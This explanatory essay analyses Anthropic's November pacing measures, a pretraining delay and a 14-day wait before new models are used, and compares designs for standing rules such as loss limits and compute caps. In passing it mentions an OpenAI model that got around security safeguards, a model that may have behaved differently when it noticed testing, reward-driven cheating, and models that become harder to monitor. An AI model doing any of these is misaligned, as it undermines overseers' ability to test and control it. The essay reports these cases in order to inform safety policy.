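Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November, so a misleading essay can now be securities fraud. The main US antifraud rule covers any public statement that matters to investors, even one posted on a chief executive's personal website. An investor who sues must generally show that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, and that the investor lost money as a result.

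Amodei said that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, a factual claim that would have been false if the company had secretly been running the training in December. He also said that Anthropic "will adopt" a 14-day wait. That is a promise, and breaking a promise is not normally fraud unless the speaker never meant to keep it or hid a known reason why it would fail. He called the wait an experiment, so investors had notice that it might end.

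Investors can recover only financial losses, which may have little to do with safety. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay, when the price rose, might have a case if the price fell after the delay turned out to be fake. But if Anthropic really waited and then started in January with its security work unfinished, the price might rise on the news, and shareholders would have no loss to claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces securities law, can act without proving that investors lost money, but it too would have to prove that a statement was misleading.

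If thieves stole the weights of a model that Anthropic had trained too early and used them to cause harm, victims could also cite Amodei's essay as evidence that the company knew it needed better security. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield them. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself. In this example, liability would apply only after the theft.

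### Whether to rely on Anthropic's word

Anthropic's critics had already cited a withdrawn commitment before the essay appeared. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. This may be the same statement that the Techkoll summary attributed to Tegmark's institute.

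The statement came 12 days before the essay, so it is not a judgment on the new measures. But in its February decision, Anthropic removed a duty from its policy with the board's approval and a published explanation, and it could end the 14-day bar much more easily.

Nolan presents Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period as an attempt to address such concerns. In the essay, Amodei defended the company's "Race to the Top" strategy. He wrote that it aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to use competition to spread them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He also wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue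 or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism, with some reservations, but considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic makes a poor bargain by encouraging competitors to copy its safety practices while also encouraging them to race toward superintelligence. He also disputes the record of sacrifice, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

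Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's example affects rivals. Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, though OpenAI then delivered less. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. However, OpenAI had delayed some training in September after one of its models got around security safeguards. That delay can't have been a response to Anthropic's, which Amodei announced two months later.

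The recruiting strategy also gives Anthropic a reason to keep its word, because employees who joined for its safety practices may leave or protest if it abandons them. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage argued that if Anthropic faked a pause now, it would lose the trust people still have in it for very little gain. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain could be enormous. If that is right, concern for its reputation will restrain Anthropic less during those months, when the measures are most important.

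Amodei hopes to "formalize" the measures, which would reduce this dependence on trust, but he gave no date, and Anthropic's recent lobbying gives critics reason for doubt. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash.

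Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some of Amodei's ideas on pacing because they were so new. The company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language, he wrote in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline that included a waiting period, which is some evidence that the company really was working on them. But Anthropic could bind itself more firmly to the 14-day bar without Congress by adding the bar to its California compliance framework. Using a new model on day 5 would then break state law.

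## Ways to turn the measures into standing rules

Amodei hopes to formalize Anthropic's November measures "over time". An amended Anthropic policy or a law passed by Congress would have to specify what triggers each rule and what lifts it. The 14-day bar would be fairly easy to write down. The pretraining delay would be much harder, because it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its alignment and security, and nobody has a good test for alignment.

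Rules of this kind go by the name of "pacing". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the word to mean moderating when developers in one country, or internationally, build AIs above a given level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knows what this would involve, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Four designs are specific enough to compare:

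| Design | Trigger | What it limits | How outsiders could check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model reaches, or the company expects it to reach, a stated level of dangerous ability | Training or deployment, until safeguards improve to match | Test the model and review the safeguards | The tests are ambiguous, and reviewers under pressure accept weak safeguards |
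| Waiting period | The company finishes training a stronger model | Use of that model to build its successors, for a fixed time | Inspect logs of who used the model and why | The company relabels its research, or the time runs out before anyone understands the model |
| Limit on pretraining loss | The next model would predict text better than an agreed level | Pretraining beyond that level | Measure the loss on a shared set of texts | Models improve in later training instead, or the company distorts the measurement |
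| Cap on research computing | An agreed start date | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Audit records of computing use | The company relabels its research, or learns to do more with less |

### Blocking models until safety catches up

The fifth of Amodei's principles for legislation, which Lifland quotes, would bar a company from training or deploying a model past a set level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the first version of Anthropic's policy, except that a law would bind competitors too. Binding competitors would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its duty to pause, but it would not make the thresholds clearer or the tests better.

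The design rewards safety work because a company that finishes its safeguards early can train early. A waiting period or a cap on computing doesn't, because it lasts just as long however careful the company is.

The trigger is hardest to write for pretraining, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The rule has to rely on a forecast or on the previous model's abilities, and the two can lead to different decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development. Seven weeks later, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A law based on observed acceleration might not have stopped the next training run, while one based on expected acceleration would have stopped it based on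 a forecast that Anthropic kept private.

### Making new models wait

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, so the drafter's main choices are its length and what counts as a new model. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguish a lag from a freeze in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a six-month lag, researchers may use only models that are at least six months old or no more capable than those, so the permitted models improve over time. A freeze sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research, however long the company waits.

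Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much capability researchers would give up during waits of different lengths. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Kaplan published on 4 December, gives three unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. During a 14-day wait for the November model, researchers could have used the September one, which scored 4.5 points lower. A three-month wait would have left them with something close to the August model, which scored 10.5 points lower than the November one.

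That gap is also a risk if the rule ever ends, because researchers would get several months of progress in their tools at once and development could speed up suddenly. Longer waits therefore need a plan to lift them gradually.

### Limiting how well models predict text

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, averaged over text held back from training. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. Perplexity expresses the average loss as a number of choices. An average loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always guessing between two equally likely tokens.

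In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies use this measure to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's results. He argued that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so companies can use loss as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. They can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

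Pachocki proposes that developers commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not pass the first limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the systems that monitor models' written reasoning. Then they would agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

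OpenAI may be close to that range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. 机器之心 reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would enter the range about two and a half months after that model and leave it by the fourth month, around March 2027. This linear projection rests on less than a year of data, but it would leave little time to negotiate a limit.

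A shared limit would also need a shared unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1.2 on a word, the one that treats it as a single token scores 1.2 per token, while the one that splits it into three scores 0.4. Dividing the loss by the number of letters instead would remove the advantage of shorter tokens, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a common test set.

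Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit by itself, for three reasons.

His best-supported objection is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. The table gives figures from his article that 机器之心 and Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company, but the capability scores use one scale for all companies.

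| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

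He also expects companies to distort the measure once it restricts them. They could change how training winds down, or train partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, which would worsen the loss without worsening the final model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost no revenue by doing this. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some real words. An auditor would catch that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a new training method was a trick or an honest improvement.

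Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe, because companies would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. One flawed reward can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments. As evidence, he published misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four recent models that went through the same round of later training. The scores fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

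Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved differently under test. Better pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. He has an interest in the outcome, because his company plans a large pretraining run in January.

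If he is right, though, the objection also applies to Anthropic's own delay. A standing rule that postponed only pretraining would let the company spend the time on heavier reinforcement learning of the models it already has. Kaplan's data show that it had a suitable one, the November internal model, which had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. This also fits the commenter Archimedes' suspicion that the delay came at a natural break after a pretraining run.

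Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures. The first is a capability score taken after all training, the second is a direct test of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the third is a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models, and a waiting period would give them time. These additions cover what loss alone misses, but each measure would still need a limit, and someone would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed.

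Larsen and colleagues support even a plain loss limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and the industry could extend it later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. Those methods could leak, or a company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted.

### Capping the computing power used for AI research

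A limit on the size of individual training runs would be easy to state but would probably miss the strongest models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. California and New York use that number to define a frontier model. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), preferred loss to computing power as a measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently.

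The AI Futures Project would instead cap all the computing power a company spends on making models more capable, including experiments. Dean and Larsen give the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Under their example cap, capabilities research falls to 19%, while customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. Independent auditors would verify the company's figures. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of runaway AI progress, by a year.

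A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research allows more research as a company buys more computers. Suppose the company in the example has 100 units of computing power and triples that every year. A 15% cap would immediately cut its capabilities research from 64 units to 15. The same cap would allow 45 units after one year and 135 after two, more than twice what the company used before the cap. elifland and romeo also expect the cap to cause an immediate slowdown and deployment lags to have longer-term benefits. They consider the cap as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

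The project prefers such blunt limits because it distrusts pacing by safety cases, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe and must stop if it can't. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that no one knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under great pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover also thinks such a system would slow development too late and would miss dangers that don't come from deployment, such as the theft of research from a company with weak security.

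Amodei's principle avoids part of this criticism because it would also block training and makes security one of the conditions. It still has the problem of unprincipled judgments, which is serious for alignment.

The best reply is that a cap only postpones those judgments. Someone must still decide when it is safe to lift the cap, and will need the risk assessments that Westover considers immature. Westover partly accepts this by including a science of risk assessment among the things to develop during the slowdown. In the meantime, a cap doesn't make the permitted research safer. According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic favors blocking internal deployment over moving compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment.

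Where the freed computing power goes also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. In a case with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance to 51%. The best tested rule that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. In Dean and Larsen's example, by contrast, most of the freed power goes to customers. Gan's result suggests that a cap should reserve a share of computing power for safety research. It doesn't refute the case for a long slowdown, because the model limits how long the regulator may delay any capability.

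A fixed limit could start now because it doesn't require mature science. A threshold with a tested exit could later replace it wherever good tests exist, probably first for security.

### A sample amendment to Anthropic's policy

The amendment sketched here would add the pretraining delay and the 14-day bar to the Responsible Scaling Policy, using a capability threshold for the delay and a waiting period for the bar. It is meant to illustrate the drafting choices, not to forecast what Anthropic will adopt.

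| Part | Pretraining rule | 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any pretraining run that Anthropic expects to lead to a model more capable than its best existing one | Any model, released or not, that scores higher than the last model to complete its wait |
| Trigger | Anthropic finds that it has met the AI research threshold, through either observed or expected progress | The bar starts with the first usable version; the 14 days start when Anthropic registers the final version with its embedded evaluators |
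| Exit test | Outside testers confirm a list of security controls fixed in advance, and Anthropic shows what it has changed in response to each serious alignment fault in its previous model | 14 days have passed and the review before internal deployment has approved the model |
| Exceptions | Experiments below a stated size, and runs solely for safety research | Safety testing and security work, but not producing training data for a successor |
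| Reporting | Public notice when a delay starts and ends, with the test results in the next Risk Report | Logs of every use for the evaluators, and a public count of exceptions |
| Who decides | The Responsible Scaling Officer applies the test; only the board can waive it, with public reasons before the run starts | The officer grants exceptions; only the board can shorten the wait |

The scope depends on expected capability because a compute threshold would exclude most recent Claude models. The 14-day rule uses annawang's method of comparing each model with the last one that was delayed.

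The alignment half of the exit test is the weakest part. It requires Anthropic to respond to the faults it has found, but a model can have others. A stricter test would require a convincing argument that the next model will be aligned. Westover thinks no one can make that argument, so the stricter test could turn a six-week delay into an indefinite one. The pretraining rule also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and to meet Kaplan's objection it would have to include large reinforcement learning runs on existing models.

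Under this text, Anthropic would breach its policy if it started a covered run on 11 January before finishing the listed security controls, unless the board had publicly waived the test. Amodei's own satisfaction would not be enough to allow the run. A team that used a new model on day 5 to design its successor would also breach the policy, and a colleague could report the breach through the company's existing channel.

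Anthropic can currently amend its policy and apply the new version on the same day, so it could repeal either rule just before breaking it. The amendment could require 30 days' public notice before any change that loosens it. Anthropic then could not repeal the 14-day rule in time to exempt a model whose 14 days had already started.
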